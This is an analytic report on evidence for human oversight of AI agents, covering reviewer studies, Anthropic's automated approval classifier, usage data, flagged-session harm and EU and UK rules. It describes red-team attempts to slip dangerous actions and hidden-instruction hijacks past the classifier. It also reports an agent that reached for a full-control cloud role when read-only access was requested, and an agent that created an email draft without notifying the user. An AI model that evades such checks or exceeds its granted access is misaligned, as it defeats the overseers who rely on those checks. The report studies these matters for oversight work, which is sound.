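In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested whether AI can help human reviewers check facts in AI-written text. They asked people recruited online to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models was accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine judged the same sentences. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote among several people 80.6%, and the AI 87.7%.

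The AI was better than people overall but worse on the sentences it was unsure about. Jain and colleagues had it judge each sentence 50 times and treated the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences with confidence of 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Giving those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

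The researchers then gave the human raters help from the AI in nine forms. When raters saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had judged wrongly. The best form showed only search results and quotations from sources. It raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly and made no significant difference on the others (61.5% without help and 64.0% with it). Combining the AI with majority votes from people who had this kind of help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%.

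The benefit of the help did not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, the raters had improved with practice, and individuals working without help were right 82.7% of the time. Search results and quotations no longer made them more accurate, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than no help. An operator could not assume that help that worked for new reviewers would keep working as they gained experience.

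*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier Google DeepMind work, tried similar methods on 3,957 items closer to safety work, such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. The study collected judgements from 416 people and took a majority of three for each item. Without help, these panels were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all items, the panels were right and Sonnet was wrong, so a perfect way of choosing between the two would have reached 78%.

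Shi and colleagues tried 260 rules for combining the human and AI judgements. On average, even the best rule for each method did slightly worse than relying on either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Helping the raters made their errors more like the AI's. One kind of help offered up to three possible answers with reasons, and the other split the task into smaller questions, most of which the AI had already answered. Without help, panels gave the right answer on about 37% of the items the AI got wrong, compared with only 21% or 22% with either kind of help.

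The smaller questions still raised overall accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on unsafe agent plans, the panels' accuracy fell from 89.7% to 84.9% with the smaller questions and to 81.2% with the suggested answers, which for a safety case means a lower catch rate. The comparison between groups with and without help was not randomised, and the researchers deliberately chose tasks on which the models often failed, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

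### The dispute over automating approval

Anthropic and its critics agree that asking people to approve every action does not work. Anthropic points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts. It instead lets a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, decide on the routine ones. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

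Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, want developers and operators to redesign agents and workplaces around the reviewer. They argue that supervising automation erodes the skill and attention that supervision requires, and that approvals given by tired people may become training data and teach models to produce work that is easy to approve without scrutiny. Their proposals include having reviewers record a view before seeing the agent's, grouping related actions into one review, scheduling breaks and rotations, and planting known errors to detect when a reviewer's attention slips. They acknowledge that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, likewise argue that a person in the loop is not enough.

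Mitchell and colleagues also accept automated checks, but only for properties that need no judgement. Anthropic's classifier, however, has to judge whether the user's words authorised an action. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up" some proposed changes does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history.

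Anthropic has the more direct evidence, and the tester study is the strongest part of it. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions, so other differences between the groups could explain some of the gap.

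Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, tried to get invented dangerous actions past it, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without any check.

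In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through and asks for independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following a project's plausible instructions to install a malicious package, and would rather limit what agents can access.

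Mitchell and colleagues report no new experiment and rely on earlier automation research, studies of heavy AI users, and developers' own accounts of losing concentration. Experiments on individual remedies have had mixed results. Planted targets made Becker's students better at finding similar targets, and showing evidence without a verdict helped Jain's raters only until they had more practice. In Schlicker and colleagues' trial, physicians who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were no more accurate.

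Their best argument against the tester study is that Anthropic compared its classifier with an ordinary prompt rather than a better one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without revealing what it would do. Testers might have stopped more commands if the prompt had read "this will delete the customer database". However, Yan's participants saw plain descriptions of every action and still let many excessive ones through.

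Automated checks have the same difficulty when they read only the text of a command. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested them on pairs of tasks with identical commands, where a tool the command used was dangerous in one task and harmless in the other. Checks that read only the text tended to block both. Checks that used a command's observed effects reduced both harm and needless blocking.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) offers a way to combine the two positions. It treats a reviewer's attention as limited, so each prompt about a harmless action leaves less attention for a dangerous one. An agent that prompts the reviewer five times a day could therefore be safer than one that does so 500 times. The argument is based on modelling rather than observations of people, and Yan's trial found no such benefit over 18 actions.

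Neither side has measured what happens to reviewers after months of automated approval. Anthropic's design still depends on them for high-stakes changes and for cases the classifier doesn't resolve, though they may have had little recent practice. Mitchell and colleagues expect reviewers without recent practice to do badly. A trial could test this by assigning some teams to automated approval and others to redesigned prompts, then planting rare dangerous actions in their ordinary work for several months.

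## Usage data and surveys: how people supervise AI in practice

An experiment with planted errors measures how well people check an AI system on tasks a researcher has set up, but it can't show how often people check when they use the system for their own purposes. Developers can see part of this by analysing, in aggregate, their usage data, which records how people use a deployed product.

Usage data can help support claims in the tree about how many people leave the checks switched on and how much material reviewers face in a normal week. It can't provide a catch rate, because nobody knows how many dangerous actions the records contain.

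### How developers study use in aggregate

A coding agent's software can log each click on "approve", each interruption and the length of each session. Other information, such as whether a person was really supervising, requires reading the conversation. There are too many conversations for staff to read, and most are private, so developers have a model read them, answer fixed questions about each one and group similar cases. Staff see only the totals for groups above a minimum size.

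Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) applied this method to 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents. A tool call is a single action by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified 80% of the calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% as having a person involved in some way, and 0.8% as irreversible.

The 73% is an upper limit, so these figures are less reassuring than they look. When staff checked a sample, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes detected a person where there was none. Anthropic also saw each call in isolation, so it could not tell whether somebody reviewed the result later or whether the call was part of a test. The minimum group size protects privacy, but it also removes tasks that only a few customers perform, and data on those tasks matter most for an argument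 about rare misuse.

If Claude misses a security flaw while writing code, it may miss the flaw again when grading the session. Anthropic checks its graders against automatic records where it can. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code did show code changes in the logs. However, the logs don't record whether those changes were safe.

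In the same study, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and about 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Execution decisions include which commands to run, so the agent makes most of the choices that a permission prompt is meant to check.

The study also found that users whom the model rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests. In a safety case, this gap would be limited evidence that knowledgeable users supervise better, because the same model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. A user who gives precise instructions and confirms that the result works may score higher on both.

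### Two readings of what experienced users do

The autonomy study also measured how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, users also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.

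Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that oversight requires people to be in a position to intervene, and that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more skeptical, noting that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

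The reasons people gave for interrupting, as classified by Claude, slightly favour the second reading. In 32% of interruptions, the largest group, people supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped the agent because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others they had enough help to carry on alone. If these shares are the same for new and experienced users, interruptions to correct the agent rise from about 1.6% of turns for new users to about 2.9% for experienced users. That increase is small compared with the doubling of sessions without approval.

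An interruption also comes later than a prompt. The claim tree requires dangerous actions to reach a reviewer before they take effect, so an engineer who stops the agent after watching it delete a folder has not met the requirement. The delay hardly matters for mistakes that are easy to undo, which are probably most mistakes in software.

It is also uncertain whether experience causes either change. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then was using the agent about five times a day. These people probably differed from the average new user from the start, and users who disliked the agent had already left. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention. It also notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the trend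 may reflect people discovering the settings.

Among customers who build their own agents, the model detected human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. This drop is unsurprising, because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. But a safety case that uses the average across all tasks would overstate supervision of the most complex work.

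A separate dataset casts doubt on how much an agent's requests for clarification can make up for gaps in human oversight. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, especially on complex tasks, and regards this as a form of oversight. *SWE-chat* (2026), a public collection of real coding sessions, found that users interrupted more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than Claude Code asked for clarification (3.0% to 3.2%). The two studies may define a request for clarification differently, and people whose sessions end up in a public dataset may not be typical. Until a developer knows which pattern holds for its own users, it should not rely on the agent to ask before making a serious mistake.

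In *SWE-chat*, users also raised milder objections, correcting or pushing back on the agent after about 46% of prompts, even in sessions where they relied on it to write all the code. This is good evidence that people read at least some of the output. They probably object mostly to work that isn't what they wanted, which is easier to notice than a security flaw.

### Approvals, rejections and bypassed checks

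Users approved 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026, up from 93% in a March post. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many people click without reading, but the rate alone can't show that. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts, and a more reliable agent would raise the rate further. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands is better evidence of inattention.

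People are much more critical of plans. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. This fits the finding that people make most of the planning decisions, and it suggests that they pay attention when the question concerns what they want. But users usually reject a plan to get a better one, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans. For the payments firm, the figure is a reason to put important safety questions, such as whether the agent may touch the live customer database, in the plan rather than in one of dozens of later prompts.

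Many users have also arranged to see fewer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. The rule covered any command for 5% of active users, and for another 43% it covered programs that can run almost anything, which has the same effect in practice. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

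These figures belong in the operator branch because they show how widely a catch rate applies. If reviewers stop 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, and a quarter of sessions show no prompts, the rate over all sessions is about 10%. The broad rules would reduce it further. This estimate assumes that dangerous commands are equally common in sessions with and without prompts, but people may turn off prompts mainly for harmless experiments, or mainly for long, ambitious tasks where more can go wrong.

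Even permission settings are an imperfect record of who approved an action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In one case, the user had set Claude to "Needs approval", but a model approved the creation of an email draft and Claude created it without notifying the user. The draft was harmless, but a developer that classified sessions by their settings would have recorded a human check that never took place.

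The approval figures predate Anthropic's change of default in August, so they describe a way of working that fewer people now use. A safety case written today would need data on how people behave when the automated check returns a decision to them.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's best evidence from ordinary use that the automated check is safer comes from sessions in May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to let the company use their data for training and analysis. A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. The first measured the severity of any harm, where 0 was a reversible change to a scratch file, 7 was damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The second measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

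The earlier figures of 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for the automated check are Anthropic's figures for unrequested harm at severity 7 or above. The gap held at every severity level.

Each percentage is a share of flagged sessions, so it depends on how many harmless sessions the safety systems also flag. Suppose there are 10,000 manual and 10,000 automated sessions, and 63 of each contain serious unrequested harm, all of which are flagged. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total but 2,625 automated ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two methods are equally dangerous. The systems could flag more automated sessions if, for example, a blocked command made a flag more likely. In its account, Anthropic does not explain what triggers a flag.

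Users chose their mode, which could also explain part of the gap. The grader might reasonably count a command that a user approved without reading as unrequested harm, but it needs to apply the same standard to both groups. None of these problems shows that the conclusion is wrong, and the tester experiment supports it.

Harm per 1,000 sessions of each kind, flagged or not, would be a more useful figure. Anthropic could have measured this by randomly choosing which accounts moved to the new default first. It changed the default on a known date, so it could still compare the same accounts before and after.

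### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes supervision at a company whose staff use agents for nearly everything. It reports that in August, agents worked six hours under employees' direct guidance for every hour the employees worked. Reading everything these agents produced would take even non-technical staff half their work week.

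Departments vary widely around the average. According to Hochstein (2026), *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reading a week's output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Hochstein points out that a week has only 168 hours. An engineer who did nothing else for 40 hours could read about 9% of the total.

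The estimate assumes that people read 250 words a minute and that each token of the agents' output is, on average, three-quarters of a word. That reading speed is probably too high for code, which people have to check as well as read. But nobody needs to read every word, since much of the output is intermediate steps and automatic tests can check some of the rest. Even so, the calculation rules out any claim that people review everything the agents do. A developer would instead have to claim that staff read the tenth that most needs review, and show how they find it.

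Agents give the people supervising them little help in judging which requests need attention. Hochstein quotes an engineer who complained that trivial requests and real emergencies arrive with the same level of alarm. Hochstein connects this to an old finding in automation research, that a machine working with people needs some model of what they are doing to interrupt them at the right time.

Time pressure makes careful reading even less likely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spend 80% of session time waiting for a person, and that one employee described "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. A company that regards human attention as the bottleneck has a reason to shorten reviews.

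Staff have responded by managing the agents instead of reading all their work. The share of sessions spent on this, including writing instructions for groups of agents and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10% to 22%. Some employees have one agent review another's output. This saves time, but agents that run on the same model may well miss the same errors.

Wilmers and colleagues checked whether code quality had suffered. According to 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news account of the study, they compared agent-written code with code the same employee wrote by hand, in the same month and the same part of the software, and found no significant difference in the share that staff deleted or reversed within 90 days. The comparison is careful, but staff reverse only the faults they notice. If they read less of the agents' code than of their own, defects would go unnoticed and the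 agents' code would look better than it is.

Anthropic proposes to publish regular figures on such matters. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists how well people oversee agents as one of three things the public should be able to track, and says the company will give outside evaluators enough access to monitor the figures. Outsiders would then not have to rely only on the developer's choice of what to count.

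### Consequential tasks and emotional reliance

Outside researchers have used Anthropic's data to study their own questions only once so far, in a pilot described in Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR designed the studies, Anthropic collected the data, and the teams analyzed the aggregate results themselves. Each study drew on about 250,000 conversations, from the Claude.ai chatbot for Stanford and Oxford and from Claude Code for METR.

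The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of conversations, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic’s Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026). This was especially common when people wanted professional guidance on legal or financial questions. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted, and users typically adapted the answers instead of using them word for word.

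The first result matters for the reliance branch because it means a developer can't dismiss wrong answers by saying people ask chatbots only about trivial things. The second is less reassuring than it sounds, because a person can set the direction of a conversation about a tenancy dispute without knowing that the law Claude cites doesn't apply. The analysts in the earlier experiment also tended to regard their recommendation as their own while mostly following the agent's choices. The Stanford team found that users varied in how much of Claude's output they understood.

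The pilot left out data from Team, Enterprise and API customers, so it provides little evidence about people who use Claude through an employer's account or inside another company's product. Transcripts also can't show what users did after they closed the chat.

Other usage studies have tried to measure harmful or emotional reliance on AI. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was at least 1.2 million people. Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, published in January 2026, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for signs that the model might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300 and for distorted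 actions in about one in 6,000.

These figures are not comparable because one is a share of people and the other a share of conversations, and someone who depends on a chatbot may have dozens of conversations a week. Both rely on a model to detect a condition that clinicians would hesitate to diagnose from a transcript. Neither shows how much of the harm the chatbot caused, since lonely or ill people may seek out chatbots. Their main use in a safety case is to show scale. A rate of 0.15% would barely change an average satisfaction score, but it represents as many people as live in a large city.

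Satisfaction scores may even be higher for worse conversations. *Who's in Charge?* found that users rated potentially distorting conversations more favourably than others. Similarly, people in the experiment with dishonest advisers found those advisers helpful.

### What people report and what researchers measure

Surveys are the cheapest way to learn how people use AI, and the clearest test of their reliability is a METR trial published in July 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks with AI actually took 19% longer (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%).

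The trial tested tools from early 2025, so its finding of a slowdown is out of date. The participants' misjudgment of their own work is the more lasting result, because they were skilled and judged the work soon after doing it.

METR started a second trial later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where it helped most. The same problem could affect any experiment whose control group has to work without AI, including uplift trials and tests of reliance.

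Developers have nevertheless used staff surveys in decisions about dangerous capabilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools. None thought it could. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, so wide a spread that they were probably not all estimating the same thing. Even if the 16 had been a random sample, their unanimous "no" would be compatible with about 17% of all staff answering "yes".

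Larger surveys have not settled the matter. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* reports that Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 in August 2025. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated a productivity gain of 50%. According to the site Live in the Future, Anthropic's June 2026 report "When AI Builds Itself" included a poll of 130 staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as without AI.

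Anthropic's records showed a typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, twice the increase reported in the poll. The State of AI notes that Anthropic called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. The poll is probably more accurate than the code count, but METR's trial is a reason not to treat the poll's figure as a measurement.

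How much such errors matter depends on the claim. If the danger is that AI speeds up research too much, staff who overestimate their gains make the developer too cautious, which is the safer mistake. But the 16 employees were asked what the model could replace, and they knew that a "yes" might delay a product their employer wanted to release. Surveys about reliance are likely to err in the unsafe direction, because people tend not to notice or mention how much the AI influenced them. A survey in which the payments firm's engineers say they check the agent's work carefully is therefore among the weakest evidence the firm could offer. The firm's logs of how long each change stayed open before approval would be better initial evidence.

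## Contracts, vetting and audits: evidence about operators

The payments firm owns the logs that would show how carefully it reviews its agent's changes. Several claims in the developer's safety case depend on what operators do, but the developer may never see these logs. It has to support those claims mostly with contracts and records from its own systems.

### What an operator decides and what the developer can see

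Many operators use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Each request has to contain whatever the model needs to answer it, so the servers receive a good deal of information about the operator's set-up but little about what happens outside the requests.

| Operator's decision | What normally reaches the developer through an API | What stays with the operator |
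|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The text, as part of the request | Rules that staff follow outside the software |
| Tools | A description of each tool and the model's calls to it | What the tool really does |
| Permissions | Sometimes a message that the software refused an action | Which actions the software blocks or holds for approval |
| Who may use the product | The operator's account | The people behind the account and how the operator checked them |
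| Review of output | Usually nothing | Who read it, for how long, and what they rejected |

A request from the payments firm might show that the agent can search a customer database, but not whether the database is live or a test copy, because that depends on a password the firm gave its own software.

Operators can also buy access to a model through a cloud company. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. The operator is then the cloud company's customer, and how much the developer learns about the operator depends on the agreement between the developer and the cloud company. Even changing a default can require the cloud company's cooperation. When Anthropic planned to extend automated approval to these services, it had to work with its cloud partners.

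The need for consent also limits what a developer can learn about operators. Anthropic's comparison of harm in flagged sessions covered only accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A payments firm would probably refuse, so a developer may know least about the operators with the most sensitive data.

### Usage policies and checks on customers

A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a model and gives the developer grounds to close an account. It proves that the operator accepted a duty, but a safety case needs evidence that the operator carried it out.

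McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, gives an example of the gap between what contracts require and what people do. OpenAI relies on hundreds of contractors to read users' prompts and grade the model's answers. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several of them had lost their jobs for using AI to do this work. A safety case that cited their contracts would have described the grading as human judgement when AI had done some of it. The reported cases don't show how many other contractors did the same.

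Enforcement records have a similar gap, because they leave out operators who broke the policy without being caught. Suppose a developer closes 500 accounts in a year for breaking its policy. If 600 operators broke it, the developer caught most of them, but if 5,000 did, it caught one in ten. Staff could tell these cases apart by opening test accounts that break the policy in known ways and counting how many their colleagues close. This would apply the planted-error method to the developer's own enforcement team.

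Developers can give only vetted customers access to abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands, an arrangement often called trusted access. Anthropic does this with the full biological abilities of Mythos 5. The vetting record shows who applied, what they submitted and when they passed, but not who is using the model six months later. If the developer vets an organisation and not each person in it, the safety claim also depends on how that organisation chooses its staff. Anthropic's reliance on outside vendors to vet its contractors shows how weak such indirect vetting can be.

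The number of people admitted matters as much as the quality of the vetting. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would misuse unfiltered access. A group of 300 vetted scientists would probably include no such person, while a group of 50,000 contractors would include about five. Vetting that stopped 80% of them would still let about one through. A developer who claims that only vetted people can use less protected versions should therefore state how many people that is and what share of bad applicants the vetting stops. The developer could measure that share by submitting false applications.

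### Administrator settings and defaults

Settings are better evidence than contracts because they take effect whether or not anyone remembers them, and software can record them. In Claude Code, an organisation's administrators can choose the mode sessions start in, turn off automated approval, and add "hard denies", actions the automated check must never approve even if a user asks. Garner Health used these controls to make automated approval the default for all 550 employees.

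That setting is good evidence of how the employees' sessions begin but weaker evidence of how they continue, since users can normally change mode with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic also explains that a user who wants to take an action in the hard-deny category has to leave automated mode or run the command personally. The developer's safety case should therefore report the share of actions that went through the check, which may be lower than the share of operators that switched it on.

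An agent can also change its permissions. At Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. An automated check stopped it. If the check had failed, any list of permissions written at the start of the project would have become inaccurate.

Operators that never change a setting get the developer's default. When Anthropic made automated approval the default in August 2026, the change applied to customers on Team plans unless an administrator had already set a default. Anthropic kept the feature optional for Enterprise customers and those using the API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. A July safety case that relied on permission prompts could have become wrong for a Team customer in August without that customer doing anything. The developer should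 record whether an operator chose each setting or inherited it, because an inherited setting is not evidence that the operator considered the risk.

How much a setting matters also depends on the model. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions could hijack an agent, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's coding agent. The attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when the agent had full access and 5.83% of the time when Codex reviewed its actions automatically. With Anthropic's latest models, they almost never succeeded, even without a check. An operator that switched the check off would therefore have taken a much bigger risk with OpenAI's model than with Anthropic's. Anthropic paid for the test. OpenAI has since released a new version of its review feature, so the current gap may differ.

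### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work. The payments firm is a deployer when its engineers use the coding agent. If it built a model into a product and sold it, it could be a provider too. (The Act also uses the word "operator", but for all of these parties.)

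Its main duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. The law firm Cooley lists systems for employment decisions, education, credit and insurance as examples. The payments firm's coding agent would probably not be high-risk, but a system that decided which of the firm's customers could borrow money probably would be.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone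 acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The article does not set a minimum share of faults that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply a clear manual and a stop button without ever testing whether overseers notice a fault. Most of the physicians in the heart sound trial did not notice one. The overseers' task is also difficult. Oversight is mainly for risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation? (2025)* explains that those requirements include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The errors that remain may well be the ones that people find hardest to see.

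The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system. They must suspend use of a system they have reason to think presents a serious risk, and immediately tell the provider about serious incidents. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them.

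These duties match much of the operator branch of the claim tree, but they don't guarantee that the developer receives any evidence. Article 26 does not require deployers to send their logs to the provider. The provider may also be a software vendor that built its product on the developer's model, so an incident report could reach the vendor but not the developer. Deployers can organise their own staff as they choose when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, so two firms with the same instructions may supervise the same system quite differently.

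Most of these duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Duty | Date from which it applies |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| AI Office's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for stand-alone high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or credit | 2 December 2027 |
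| Articles 14 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Compliance deadline for high-risk systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems that are on the market before the relevant date come under these rules only if their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore still be using a credit system in 2029 that neither article covers. The regulation also softened a duty that already applied to all deployers. They must now take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but they no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about it.

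Some firms have little documentary evidence of human oversight. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as their documentation. A chart shows who reports to whom, but not whether the overseer has the training or time to overrule a system.

### What the code of practice asks of developers

The EU's rules for general-purpose models apply directly to developers, and a voluntary code describes one way to comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among its signatories. The code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

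A developer that signs this chapter sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report before it releases such a model. The report must describe how people have used the model and how the developer expects them to use it. It must also explain the developer's uncertainties and assumptions about use and about how others will build the model into AI systems. The developer must name foreseeable conditions under which its argument for the model's safety would fail, and update the report if it has reason to believe that argument no longer holds. The code's examples of such a reason include a material change in how people use the model.

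This is close to the list of assumptions that a module in a safety case needs. The code also lists the level of human oversight and the number of business users as possible sources of risk. But a developer can state an assumption about operators without testing it. The developer must also keep a detailed description of how the model fits into AI systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware", so a developer that asked its customers few questions would have less to write down.

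The code gives examples of ways to monitor a model after release, including user feedback, incident report forms, and information about breaches of the model's use restrictions. Developers must consider these examples but need not use each one, and audits of operators are not among them. Developers need to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside researchers may be unable to check the report's assumptions about operators.

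### Whether a person's presence counts

The UK has no equivalent of the EU AI Act. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) calls for one, along with a new regulator. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, highlights its statement that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful human involvement. Writing about automated decisions about people, the committee argued that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output.

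Crick, a scientific adviser in the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also be allowed to act on their own view and be able in practice to do so in the time available. These conditions would exclude many of the arrangements in the earlier experiments. The analysts who mostly sided with the agent on questions of method had full authority to disagree, but their view was not independent of the agent's. A tester who approved a dangerous command after 50 prompts was independent but had probably stopped paying attention.

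The committee also objects that large developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. This affects how much weight a contract deserves in a safety case, because a clause that makes the operator responsible for reviewing output may protect the developer in court without raising the catch rate.

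The committee's statement is a recommendation, not law. The government had two months to respond, and the campaign group Privacy International says the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Measuring what operators do

None of these contracts, settings and laws measures how well operators supervise a model. Crick cites a 2022 review by Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that such policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably. This gives a developer reason to doubt the policies, but does not show what share of operators follow them.

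Anthropic's study of tool calls by customers' agents comes closer, because it draws on what operators did rather than what they signed. But it missed any review that took place afterwards, which some operators rely on.

Anthropic's descriptions of customers that use automated approval suggest how common this might become, though Anthropic chose which customers to describe. At Adobe, agents build and check pricing pages, then hand engineers the finished changes to review. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, research agents work overnight and return finished changes by morning. In both descriptions, review comes after the agent has acted, so it may miss a harmful action that left no trace in the code. Anthropic also reports that organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted automated approval produce about 25% more code changes, though they may have been growing faster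 anyway. The same increase at the payments firm would give a reviewer 50 changes a day instead of 40.

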